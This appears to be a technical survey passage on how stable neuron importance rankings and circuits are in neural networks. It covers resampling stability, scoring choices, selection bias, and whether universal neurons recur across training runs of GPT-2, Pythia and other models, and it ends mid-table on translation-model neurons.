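Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked the neurons of one fixed language model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, on growing numbers of Python programming problems. Their score starts from the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term, aⱼvⱼ, per neuron. If d is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as the whole sum, neuron j's contribution at one position in the text is

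eⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ · d)

These contributions add up to the length of the layer's output. A neuron can have a large activation and still score near zero if other neurons cancel most of its output. The final score is the average of eⱼ over many text positions minus a margin for uncertainty, so if two neurons have the same average, the one whose contribution varies less ranks higher.

The score is a proxy, because it describes what a layer writes but doesn't account for what later layers do with it. An ablation check suggests it is useful. Wang and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in every layer, skipping those that also ranked high on general text. Accuracy fell from 82% to 3% on the programming problems, but only from 94% to 85% on a set of maths problems.

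The stability test compared the neurons selected from part of the data with those selected from all 378 problems. In this test, the seed determines which problems are sampled. The table gives the Jaccard index, averaged over layers, and the share of neurons the two selections have in common, which I calculated from the first column.

| Problems used | Feed-forward, top 1% | Share in common | Feed-forward, top 10% | Attention, top 1% |
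|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | about 73% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | about 83% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | about 90% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | about 94% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | about 96% | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The top 1% of a layer is 97 of its 9,728 feed-forward neurons, so with ten problems about 26 of those 97 differ. Ten problems supply about 2,600 text positions, but positions within one answer resemble each other, so the number of problems is probably the better measure of how much independent evidence a ranking has.

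These figures overstate the ranking's stability, because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. With all 378 problems, the index would be 1 however noisy the scores were. For a rough correction, suppose a neuron's score is an average over problems, and its value varies between problems with variance σ². Scores from n of the N problems then differ from the full-set scores with variance σ²(1/n − 1/N), while scores from two separate sets of N problems differ with variance 2σ²/N. These variances are equal when n = N/3, or 126 problems here. Two fresh sets of 378 problems should therefore agree about as well as a 126-problem subset agrees with the full set. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives a Jaccard index of roughly 0.84, or 91% of neurons in common. The overlap with a retrained copy of this model would therefore have to be compared with a baseline of about 91%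 rather than 100%.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, report a higher figure, 0.973, for neurons in an image classifier, but it measures a narrower kind of variation. They start from 50 images of a class, delete each image with probability 0.6, and select the highest-scoring neurons in each layer using the images that remain. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep only the neurons selected in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 0.973 is the average Jaccard index between 40 runs of the whole procedure, which use the same network and the same 50 images but different seeds for the random deletions. The figure mainly shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the final selection depend little on the random deletions. Another 50 images of the same class might still give a different selection, and the formal guarantee in these image experiments covers a change of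 one image.

Changing the kind of input alters the ranking far more than changing the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues also ranked Qwen3-4B's neurons separately on maths problems, programming problems and Wikipedia text. Of the feed-forward neurons that made at least one of the three top-1% lists, only 8.5% made all three, compared with 26.4% for attention. At most about 22% of any single feed-forward list was therefore common to all three. The set of important neurons in Qwen3-4B is well defined only for a given kind of input.

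A ranking can also miss neurons that matter only on rare inputs. A neuron that matters on one input in a thousand will look unimportant in about 90% of samples of 100 inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the same difficulty in neuron identification, which labels a neuron by searching a list of concepts, such as "cat", for the one that best matches its activations. For one common measure of match, their error bound requires about 250 times as much data for a concept present in 0.1% of images as for one present in half of them. They therefore apply the bootstrap to the images and report a set of possible concepts instead of one. Their bootstrap tests whether a neuron's label is stable. The same method could test its rank, but a stable label does not imply a stable rank.

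Circuits are less stable under the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues tested them in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using three simple language tasks. The components of these circuits are edges, the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, so each is much larger than a neuron. Across models and tasks, circuits from two resampled data sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, well below the minimum of 0.8 that the researchers propose. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones.

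However, the index was about 0.79 when they generated new data and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They take this to mean that rewording changes the general mechanism less than sampling noise changes its individual edges. I find the gap hard to interpret. A bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size, so some other difference between the conditions may be responsible, and 0.56 may be too low to use as a ceiling.

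### Other scores

Two scores can select very different neurons from the same network and the same inputs. For each of several scores, Wang and colleagues used the programming problems to choose five feed-forward neurons per layer, then zeroed them. The table shows accuracy afterward on the maths problems and on HumanEval+, a second set of programming problems.

| Score used to choose the neurons | HumanEval+ | Maths |
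|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 83.5% | 94.4% |
| RACE | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| Average contribution divided by its standard deviation | 86.6% | 93.6% |
| Activation times gradient | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Relevance propagation | 83.5% | 95.0% |

The last two scores both trace a prediction back through the network. One picked neurons that are essential to the model on both tasks, while the other picked neurons whose removal had almost no effect. The two lists therefore can't be nearly the same, although the table doesn't show how many neurons they shared.

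The second and third rows are more surprising, because both scores summarise the same measurements of eⱼ. RACE subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the average, while the other score divides the average by the standard deviation. Dividing gives a consistent neuron a high score even if its contribution is tiny. A neuron that contributes 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.001 scores 10, while one that contributes 5 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 5.

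Approximating a causal effect adds more noise. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each input separately, by replacing the signal along that edge with the signal from an altered prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half the average effect. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

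Suppose two edges differ in true importance by 10%, and a researcher wants that difference to be twice its standard error. If the errors are independent, this takes about 200 inputs when the standard deviation of each edge's score across inputs is half its average, and about 800 when the two are equal. Neighbours in a ranking often differ by much less than 10%. Averaging over more inputs reduces this noise but not a consistent bias in the approximation, so a gradient-based ranking can be very repeatable and still put the wrong neurons at the top.

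### Other settings

Even after choosing a score, an analyst has to decide how to average it, what to replace a removed signal with, and where to cut off the list. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On one task, completing a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt, the reference circuit had 28 edges. Another combination gave a circuit of ten edges, three of which were also in the reference circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so this measure gives no strong reason to prefer either.

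The index is low partly because the two circuits differ in size. Even if all ten edges of the smaller circuit had belonged to the larger one, the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. Comparing lists of different lengths causes bigger problems in a larger experiment.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would give the same account of a model. The study used GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the measure of performance and the size threshold. The options, all taken from published code, gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then produced a short statement of each circuit's size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers.

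Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour is in early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers. Fixing the performance measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59%.

Fixing the seed reduced disagreement between analyses by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This seed determines which prompts the analyst samples, so the result doesn't show that a training seed would have little effect. It also doesn't show that the prompts have little effect, because two analyses that share a seed but differ in most other settings usually disagree anyway. A better test of the prompts would vary only the seed and hold the other six choices fixed.

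Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. When only circuits of equal size were compared, disagreement was 27% for the real circuits and 42% for the random ones. Pooling all sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges, misleadingly makes the real circuits look less stable, with 73% disagreement against 68%. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small, so it always produces the same statement. These large random sets therefore never disagree with each other, which lowers the random average.

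The overlap figures also need careful interpretation because the circuits differed in size. The median pair had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but about 18% of all pairs consisted of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one, for which the index can't exceed 0.001. The overlap among circuits of equal size would be more informative. With neuron rankings, researchers can easily avoid this problem by fixing k in advance and comparing the top k neurons in each list.

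The study also covers only one model and one task. Its size threshold discarded 52% of the combinations, very unevenly across the performance measures, so a single measure accounts for over half of the remaining circuits. I'd therefore treat 73% as a description of this particular grid of choices, not as an estimate of how often real analysts disagree. The 27% at equal size is better evidence that analytic choices matter, since circuit size can't explain it.

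An analyst comparing two networks trained from different seeds can at least use identical settings for both, so that differences in settings don't add to the disagreement between their rankings. The conclusion then holds for those settings, and repeating the comparison with other reasonable settings would test whether it holds more widely.

### Why the top of a noisy ranking overstates importance

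A measured score is the neuron's true importance plus an error. Neurons reach the top of a list partly because they are important and partly because their errors happened to be positive. The top neurons' measured scores are therefore too high on average, even if the errors across the whole layer average zero. If none of the 2,000 neurons in a layer had any effect, the top-ranked one would still score about 3.4 standard errors above zero.

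If true scores and errors both follow a normal distribution, the size of the overstatement depends on reliability:

expected true score = layer average + reliability × (measured score − layer average)

Suppose the true scores of 2,000 neurons have a variance of 1 and the reliability is 0.5. The top 50 will average about 3.3 above the layer mean in measured score, but only about 1.65 above it in true score. With a reliability of 0.8, only a fifth of the measured excess would be due to error. Real ablation scores usually have a few very large values and many near zero, so the score of a neuron far above all the others is overstated less than the formula implies, and the score of a neuron just above the cut-off is overstated most.

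Yan and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error for concept labels. The best match among 1,000 concepts is more likely to have scored well by chance than a single concept chosen in advance. If match is measured by simple accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence bound is about 4 percentage points for one concept and 7 for the best of 1,000. The same reasoning applies to picking the best neuron from a layer, but a bound of several points is of little use there because removing one neuron usually changes accuracy by less than that.

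RACE subtracts an uncertainty margin from each neuron's score, which partly addresses the problem by ranking noisy neurons lower. The margin is probably too small, because its calculation treats all 98,560 text positions from the 378 problems as independent. Subtracting it also makes the score deliberately cautious, so the score doesn't estimate the neuron's true importance.

Held-out re-measurement is simpler. The researcher ranks the neurons on one half of the inputs, picks the top 50, scores those 50 again on the other half, and reports the second set of scores. The errors in the second half did not affect which neurons were picked, so they average zero for the chosen neurons. In the example with a reliability of 0.5, the average excess would drop from 3.3 to about 1.65 on fresh inputs. Picking a new top 50 from the second half would bring the bias back. The ranking is noisier because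 it uses only half the inputs. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results uses all the inputs.

Anani and colleagues build a version of this into their procedure. They use one batch of random deletions to guess whether a neuron belongs in the circuit and a fresh batch to test the guess. Both batches use the same 50 images, so the test corrects for chance in the deletions but not in the choice of images. On those same images, the classifier recognised the class 95% of the time using only the selected neurons, compared with 83% for an ordinary top-scoring selection. On OOD-CV, a separate collection of photographs with unusual backgrounds and poses, the figures were 93% and 73%. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on reusing the images, although OOD-CV covers only six classes.

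This bias can easily be mistaken for an effect of retraining. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the top 50 neurons of network A have an average excess of 3.3. Their partners in a retrained network B would average 1.65 even if retraining had left every neuron's true importance unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that retraining had halved it. Comparing B's scores with A's scores on held-out inputs avoids this error, and in this example would show no difference.

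## Whether single neurons have counterparts in a retrained network

A neuron's rank can carry over to a second training run only if the second network has a neuron that plays the same role. Several groups have looked for such counterparts by repeating a training recipe and matching neurons across runs by their activations. They found that a minority of neurons recur reliably, with the share depending on the layer, the model and how similar two neurons must be to count as a match.

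### Image classifiers

Li and colleagues based their four networks on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The four networks reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues recorded each filter's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set.

For most filters, matching by best correlation and by one-to-one assignment gave the same partner, especially where the correlation was high. These filters have a clear single counterpart, but many others have none. The table shows the share of filters in one network with no match above 0.5 in another. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which a weighted sum of one network's filters was used to predict each filter of the other.

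| Convolutional layer | Filters | No match above 0.5 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Second | 256 | 37% | 0.37 |
| Third | 384 | 63% | 0.43 |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% | 0.48 |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since one neuron then predicts only a quarter of the variance in the other. Even so, 92% of filters in the fourth layer did not reach it.

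A filter without a single counterpart may still have several partial ones, so Li and colleagues tried predicting each filter from a weighted sum of others. They also fitted versions with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, to keep the number of filters in each prediction small. The version they chose used an average of 4.7 filters per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that some neurons in these two layers have one-to-one counterparts, while other roles are spread over a few neurons.

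Under the strongest penalty, the error was close to 0.5 in every layer, which is presumably the error of a prediction that explains none of the variance. Measured against that baseline, the unpenalised sums captured about two-thirds of the variance in the first layer, a quarter in the second, and almost none in the fourth and fifth. The 2.5 filters in the second layer therefore reproduce only a small part of the target filter's behaviour.

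The fifth-layer result seems partly due to poor fitting. A moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.48 to 0.44, even though the unpenalised fit could have used the same weights, so the unpenalised fit had probably not found the best ones. Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand the poor results in layers three to five, and those results are only weak evidence that the neurons' roles in these layers disappear on retraining.

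Average activation varied widely among the neurons within each network, but the distribution of these averages was nearly identical across networks. Ranking neurons by average activation could therefore give similar values at each rank in every run, even when few of the neurons correspond.

Wang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with newer architectures, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different initialisations and compared every pair. They matched groups of neurons by weighted sums of activations, as described earlier, and set the allowed error to a fixed fraction of the length of each neuron's activation vector. This fraction is called the tolerance.

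Matches can be combined into larger matches, so each pair of layers has one maximum match that contains all the others. To find it, the algorithm starts with every neuron in both layers and deletes any neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce within the tolerance. Each deletion can make another neuron impossible to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more neurons to delete. The share of neurons that remain measures the layers' overall similarity.

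That share was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deeper networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the networks receiving the same input and, if accurate, having to produce similar outputs. They then looked for the smallest matching groups of neurons and found very few small ones, even in these layers. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learned the same thing in both networks.

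Wang and colleagues' results differ from Li and colleagues' partly because their test is stricter. Matching one neuron to one other requires a tolerance of at least √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity of their activation vectors. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 needs a tolerance of 0.87, and a tolerance of 0.5 admits only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.87. Many filters that Li and colleagues would count as matched would therefore fail. Two untrained networks also scored as somewhat similar on the measure, probably because all their neurons come from the same random distribution. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ that much or whether the measure is the wrong one.

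### Five runs of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e and trained with different random seeds. They ran all the models on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They correlated every feed-forward neuron in run a with every feed-forward neuron in the other four runs, regardless of layer.

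A high best correlation can arise without any special link between two neurons. If a signal is strong throughout a layer, almost any direction in that layer will correlate with it. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The rotated layer carries the same information, but each of its directions is a random mixture of neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i compares the two cases:

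ϱᵢ = average over the other runs m of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of run m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and direction j of the rotated layers. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with runs b to e are 0.80, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.71, and its best correlations with the rotated layers are all 0.21. The averages are 0.76 and 0.21, so the excess is 0.55.

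Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they said no principled threshold exists. Subtracting the baseline makes this much stricter than requiring a plain correlation of 0.5. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.45 has an excess of only 0.45, so it doesn't count as universal even though it has a close counterpart in every run.

By this standard, 1.23% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The paper also reports a count for GPT-2 medium of 1,253 universal neurons out of 98,304, which is 1.27%. The difference of about 44 neurons doesn't affect any conclusion.

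The high figure for GPT-2 small is harder to explain. Its share of universal neurons is more than three times that of Pythia-160M, though both models have 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universality might decline with size, but that would not explain this gap. Some other difference between the two recipes must matter, so a percentage measured on one recipe is a poor guide to another.

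Neurons that matched well in one run tended to match well in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best correlation with any neuron in each of the other runs, then compared the highest and lowest of these values. The gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. Comparing even two runs should therefore identify most of the neurons that would recur in a third. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth in the other network.

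To learn what the universal neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which marks the tokens with some property, such as containing a digit. A test fits a neuron well if knowing the property removes much of the variance in its activation. Most of the universal neurons they could classify fell into a few families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one particular word or word fragment. They sit mainly in the first two layers and are the most common kind. Some respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 English letters have a universal neuron of this type.
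- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics and contexts, such as places in Canada or text that is not in English.

Universal neurons were also off most of the time and occasionally very active, while the activations of other neurons, before the nonlinearity, roughly followed a bell curve. Universal neurons had larger incoming and outgoing weights than most neurons in the same layer. Because the training procedure penalised large weights, Gurnee and colleagues took them as a sign of importance.

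This is the first hint that recurring neurons may also rank high, but weight size is only a proxy for importance. When Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights, most simply responded to the marker that opens a text.

Several universal neurons in one network often do nearly the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the opening marker. The 1,253 universal neurons of GPT-2 medium therefore have fewer than 1,253 distinct roles, and matching by best correlation can pair several of them with the same neuron in another network. Their weights were rarely nearly identical, so the near-duplicates may respond differently to rarer inputs or reduce each other's errors.

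Types of neurons recurred across more of the network than individual neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues used outgoing weights to distinguish prediction neurons, which make a related group of tokens more likely, from suppression neurons, which make such a group less likely. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. A retrained network can therefore reproduce the number and location of neurons of each type without reproducing each neuron.

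### How much the count depends on the cut-off

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, re-examined the five runs of GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each of three thresholds for excess correlation.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.6 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
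| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the count by nearly five, while tripling the training time multiplies it by 1.2. The count roughly doubles each time the threshold drops by 0.1, and the table shows no natural boundary between universal neurons and the rest. Neurons therefore appear to range continuously from having close counterparts to having none.

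The 5.71% here and the 4.16% from Gurnee and colleagues are for the same model and the same nominal threshold, but they are not directly comparable. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over the four other runs and then applied the threshold once. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold separately to each pair of runs and averaged the resulting percentages. If a neuron's excess correlations with the four runs are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.475, so the first method does not count it. The second method counts it in two of the four pairs, which adds half a neuron to the total.

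A neuron with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 has the opposite effect, because it counts as a whole neuron under the first method and three-quarters of one under the second. But more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it. At 300,000 steps, 5.6% of neurons had an excess between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 3.3% between 0.5 and 0.6. Scoring each pair separately should therefore tend to raise the percentage. The studies also differ in the amount of text and the stage of training, so the gap of about 1.5 percentage points isn't evidence of a real difference.

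Nandan and colleagues also tracked individual neurons and found that more than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. In the last two of the twelve layers, the figure was above 90%. Neurons in the early-middle layers stopped being universal more often.

These figures still leave room for considerable turnover. If 80% to 90% of the neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps were still universal at 300,000, they made up 3.8 to 4.3 percentage points of the later 5.71%. Between a quarter and a third of the universal neurons at 300,000 steps would then be new. Some of these probably changed only slightly rather than taking on a new role, since a rise in excess correlation from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough for a neuron to count as universal.

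### When a neuron's role settles

Nandan and colleagues' first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training. By then 4.74% of neurons were universal, against 5.71% at the last checkpoint, so most of the process had happened earlier and their data can't be used to date it. Their persistence figures are also an indirect measure, because a neuron can lose its universal status when its partner in the other run changes, even if it stays the same itself.

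A direct test needs only one training run. Neurons keep their numbers during training, so one can correlate neuron 12's activations at an early checkpoint with its activations at the end. Li and colleagues proposed such a study in 2015. Wang and colleagues compared whole layers of a network before training with the same layers afterward and found that they had little in common. The random starting weights may influence which role a neuron eventually gets, but in these classifiers the neurons did not already have those roles before training.

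Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the hidden states of Pythia language models at many checkpoints. The classifiers' scores began to rise at around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by around step 10,000, which is 7% of the 143,000 steps. The directions the classifiers used kept shifting until the end of training, but by less and less.

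This suggests that the earliest checkpoint in the GPT-2 study may be too late to show most roles forming, although the two model families differ. The evidence is not conclusive for neurons, because the classifiers combined information from whole hidden states, which can keep the same information while individual neurons change what they do. Van der Wal and colleagues also noticed that the shifts roughly followed the learning rate, so part of the later stability may only reflect smaller training steps.

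Even fully trained runs answered many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of a reference run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means the same answer about 62% of the time for questions with four options chosen equally often. Two networks that disagree this often could not have identical neurons throughout.

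Of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, two had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics began to diverge from those of the other eight long before their accuracy did. A researcher with only one of these two runs could not have compared it with others to see that it was abnormal.

None of these comparisons keeps the initial weights fixed and changes only the data order. Li, Wang, Gurnee and their colleagues compared networks with different initial weights, and each new seed in the Pythia runs changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Changing either the initial weights or the data order alone produces nearly the full spread in loss or image quality, but that doesn't show how either affects individual neurons, because two runs can end with different losses even when their neurons have the same functions.

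Training two networks from identical weights but with different data orders would settle whether the starting weights largely determine each neuron's role. Each neuron starts out identical to the neuron with the same index in the other network. If these pairs are still much more similar after training than the best matches between fully independent runs, the starting weights largely decide which neuron does what. If they are no more similar, changing the data order is enough to reassign the roles.

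Repeating the experiment from later and later checkpoints would show when neurons' roles become fixed. Researchers could train a network for some number of steps, copy it, finish training the two copies with different data orders, and compare neurons that have the same index. Roles are fixed by the earliest checkpoint from which these neurons end up with the same role in both copies.

A version that takes less compute tests for linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between the two copies' weights. If many important neurons had swapped roles, averaging the weights would blend unrelated neurons and the loss should rise. But the test gives only one result for the whole network, so a few important neurons could change roles without visibly affecting the loss.

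### Larger models

Retraining a large language model several times is expensive, so the evidence at larger sizes comes from comparing different models. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between families such as GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, at sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Using about 10 million tokens of text, they kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. These models differ in architecture and sometimes in training data as well as in seed, so a neuron that recurs among them does so despite larger differences than retraining would introduce.

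The number of recurring neurons R followed a power law in the total number of neurons N:

R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Because α is below 1, larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that 50-fold increase, the number of recurring neurons would grow by a factor of 7 to 15, and their share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range.

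Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a competition for neurons: a network has more features to represent than neurons, so giving one feature its own neuron leaves fewer for the rest. In their model, the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β above 1, and sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The values of sᵣ maximise the sum of r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to the total of all sᵣ staying within a budget proportional to N.

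At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) is constant. This gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and zero for the rest

where r₀ is the rank of the last feature to get any isolation. The isolation adds up to an amount that grows as r₀^β. Setting this equal to the budget makes r₀ proportional to N^(1/β). If a neuron recurs whenever sᵣ is above some fixed level, the number of recurring neurons grows in the same way. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

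If this account is right, an importance ranking from one network would tell us more about other networks, because the most important features would get their own neurons and recur. The neurons without counterparts would hold different mixtures of minor features in each network. But the model assumes that importance decides which features get their own neurons. The power-law fit tests only how many neurons recur, and a different mechanism could produce the same count, so testing the assumption requires ablation.

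Dravid and colleagues have evidence that recurring neurons are more selective. As the Pythia models increased in size, the outgoing weights of recurring neurons pointed to smaller sets of tokens, while those of other neurons stayed unselective. In one case study, they used a single recurring neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection of code. It scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06.

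*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that, across four ImageNet models with different architectures, the better a neuron isolated a single underlying factor, the higher its best correlation with any neuron of another model. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of models. The relation was weaker among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. That test used single words without context, so it could not detect matches between neurons that respond to syntax or topic.

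### What a missing counterpart means

Figures like 1.23% depend on an arbitrary threshold, and a role can survive in a form that one-to-one matching can't detect. The matching studies therefore don't show that retraining produces an almost entirely different network.

One network could have a neuron that is active for any digit, while the retrained network has ten neurons, one for each digit. If digits are rare and each appears equally often, the any-digit neuron's correlation with each of the ten is about 0.32. In general, when k neurons that are never active together divide a role equally, each has a correlation of about 1/√k with a single neuron that covers the whole role, so no correlation exceeds 0.5 once k is above four. The any-digit neuron then has no counterpart by the usual standard, although the sum of the ten neurons reproduces it exactly. Methods that compare subspaces or learned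 features can detect such cases.

The missing counterpart is a problem for a neuron ranking, however. Ablating the any-digit neuron removes everything it contributes, while ablating one of the ten removes about a tenth of that. The first network's ranking would have a digit neuron near the top, and the second's might have none there, even though both networks handle digits in the same way. The first ranking would therefore be accurate for its own network but misleading as a description of what the training recipe produces.

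The opposite error is to assume that a neuron with a counterpart has the same rank in both networks. The ranks can differ, as in the earlier example of the duplicated comma detector, because a neuron's importance also depends on its outgoing weights and on what the rest of the network can do without it.

A low share of universal neurons doesn't rule out a stable set of top-ranked neurons, either. The top 1% of GPT-2 medium's neurons is 983 neurons, fewer than the 1,253 universal ones, so almost all of them could have counterparts if importance were concentrated in universal neurons. Only about 12 would have counterparts if importance were unrelated to universality.

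## Whether the neurons that matter most are the same across training runs

To find out whether important neurons recur, a researcher has to measure importance and recurrence in the same networks. Most experiments select the neurons with close matches in other runs, remove them and measure the damage. This can show that the selected neurons are important, but not that important neurons in general recur.

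Suppose a network has 2,000 neurons, of which 250 are important, and only 50 of the important ones have counterparts in other runs. Removing those 50 does much more damage than removing 50 neurons chosen at random from those without counterparts, because only about five of the latter are important on average. The experiment would link recurrence to importance, even though 200 of the 250 important neurons would have no counterpart in any other run.

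### Recurring neurons in translation models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. In each network, an encoder turns the source sentence into a series of activations, and a decoder writes the translation from them. Bau and colleagues trained networks to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, with three networks for each language. They trained three more to reproduce the English sentence. Within each group of three, every network learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents.

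Several scores rank the 500 neurons of the encoder's top layer by comparing them with neurons in other networks. MaxCorr is a neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in any other network. MinCorr takes the neuron's highest absolute correlation within each other network and uses the lowest of these values, so a neuron scores high only if it has a close match in every other network. A third score measures how well a weighted sum of all the neurons in another network predicts the neuron.

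To check the rankings, Bau and colleagues set groups of neurons to zero before the decoder ran, then measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human translation. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Rankings from all three scores gave similar results, as did other language pairs. Dalvi and colleagues found a larger contrast in networks with about 2,000 neurons, where erasing the top 50 lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points and erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

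This is good evidence that recurrence predicts importance in these translation models. But both comparisons include only the most and least recurrent neurons, which leaves out most of the network. Erasing 50 neurons at random would have shown how much ordinary neurons contribute.

The damage from erasing a group is also weak evidence of how much each member matters. Chen and colleagues found this with single weights. Perturbing the largest 10% of an image classifier's weights reduced accuracy by 45–80% under some kinds of perturbation, compared with 3–7% for a random set of the same size, but about a third of those large weights had minimal impact.

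Two groups of neurons can do similar damage when removed, even if they have few neurons in common. Bau and colleagues list the top ten neurons of one English–Spanish network under each score. The MaxCorr and MinCorr lists share four neurons, and only three neurons are on all three lists. Two of these three track a word's position in the sentence, and the third depends on which word it is. Two unrelated lists of ten would share 0.2 neurons on average, so the scores are clearly related, but they would still lead a researcher to study mostly different neurons.

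MaxCorr and especially MinCorr tend to give higher ranks to neurons that track position, while the score based on weighted sums tends to give higher ranks to neurons that identify words. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, while information about the current word is often spread over many. If so, a method that matches each neuron to a single counterpart in another network would miss some of the neurons that carry information about words, even important ones.

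### One role in fifteen networks

Bau and colleagues also looked for the neuron in each network that best detects whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. This is a way to match neurons by a known role rather than by their correlations. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the relevant words it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

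The table lists the three runs for each target language in order. The ranks are MaxCorr ranks among 500 neurons.

| Target language | Neuron numbers | F1 | Ranks |
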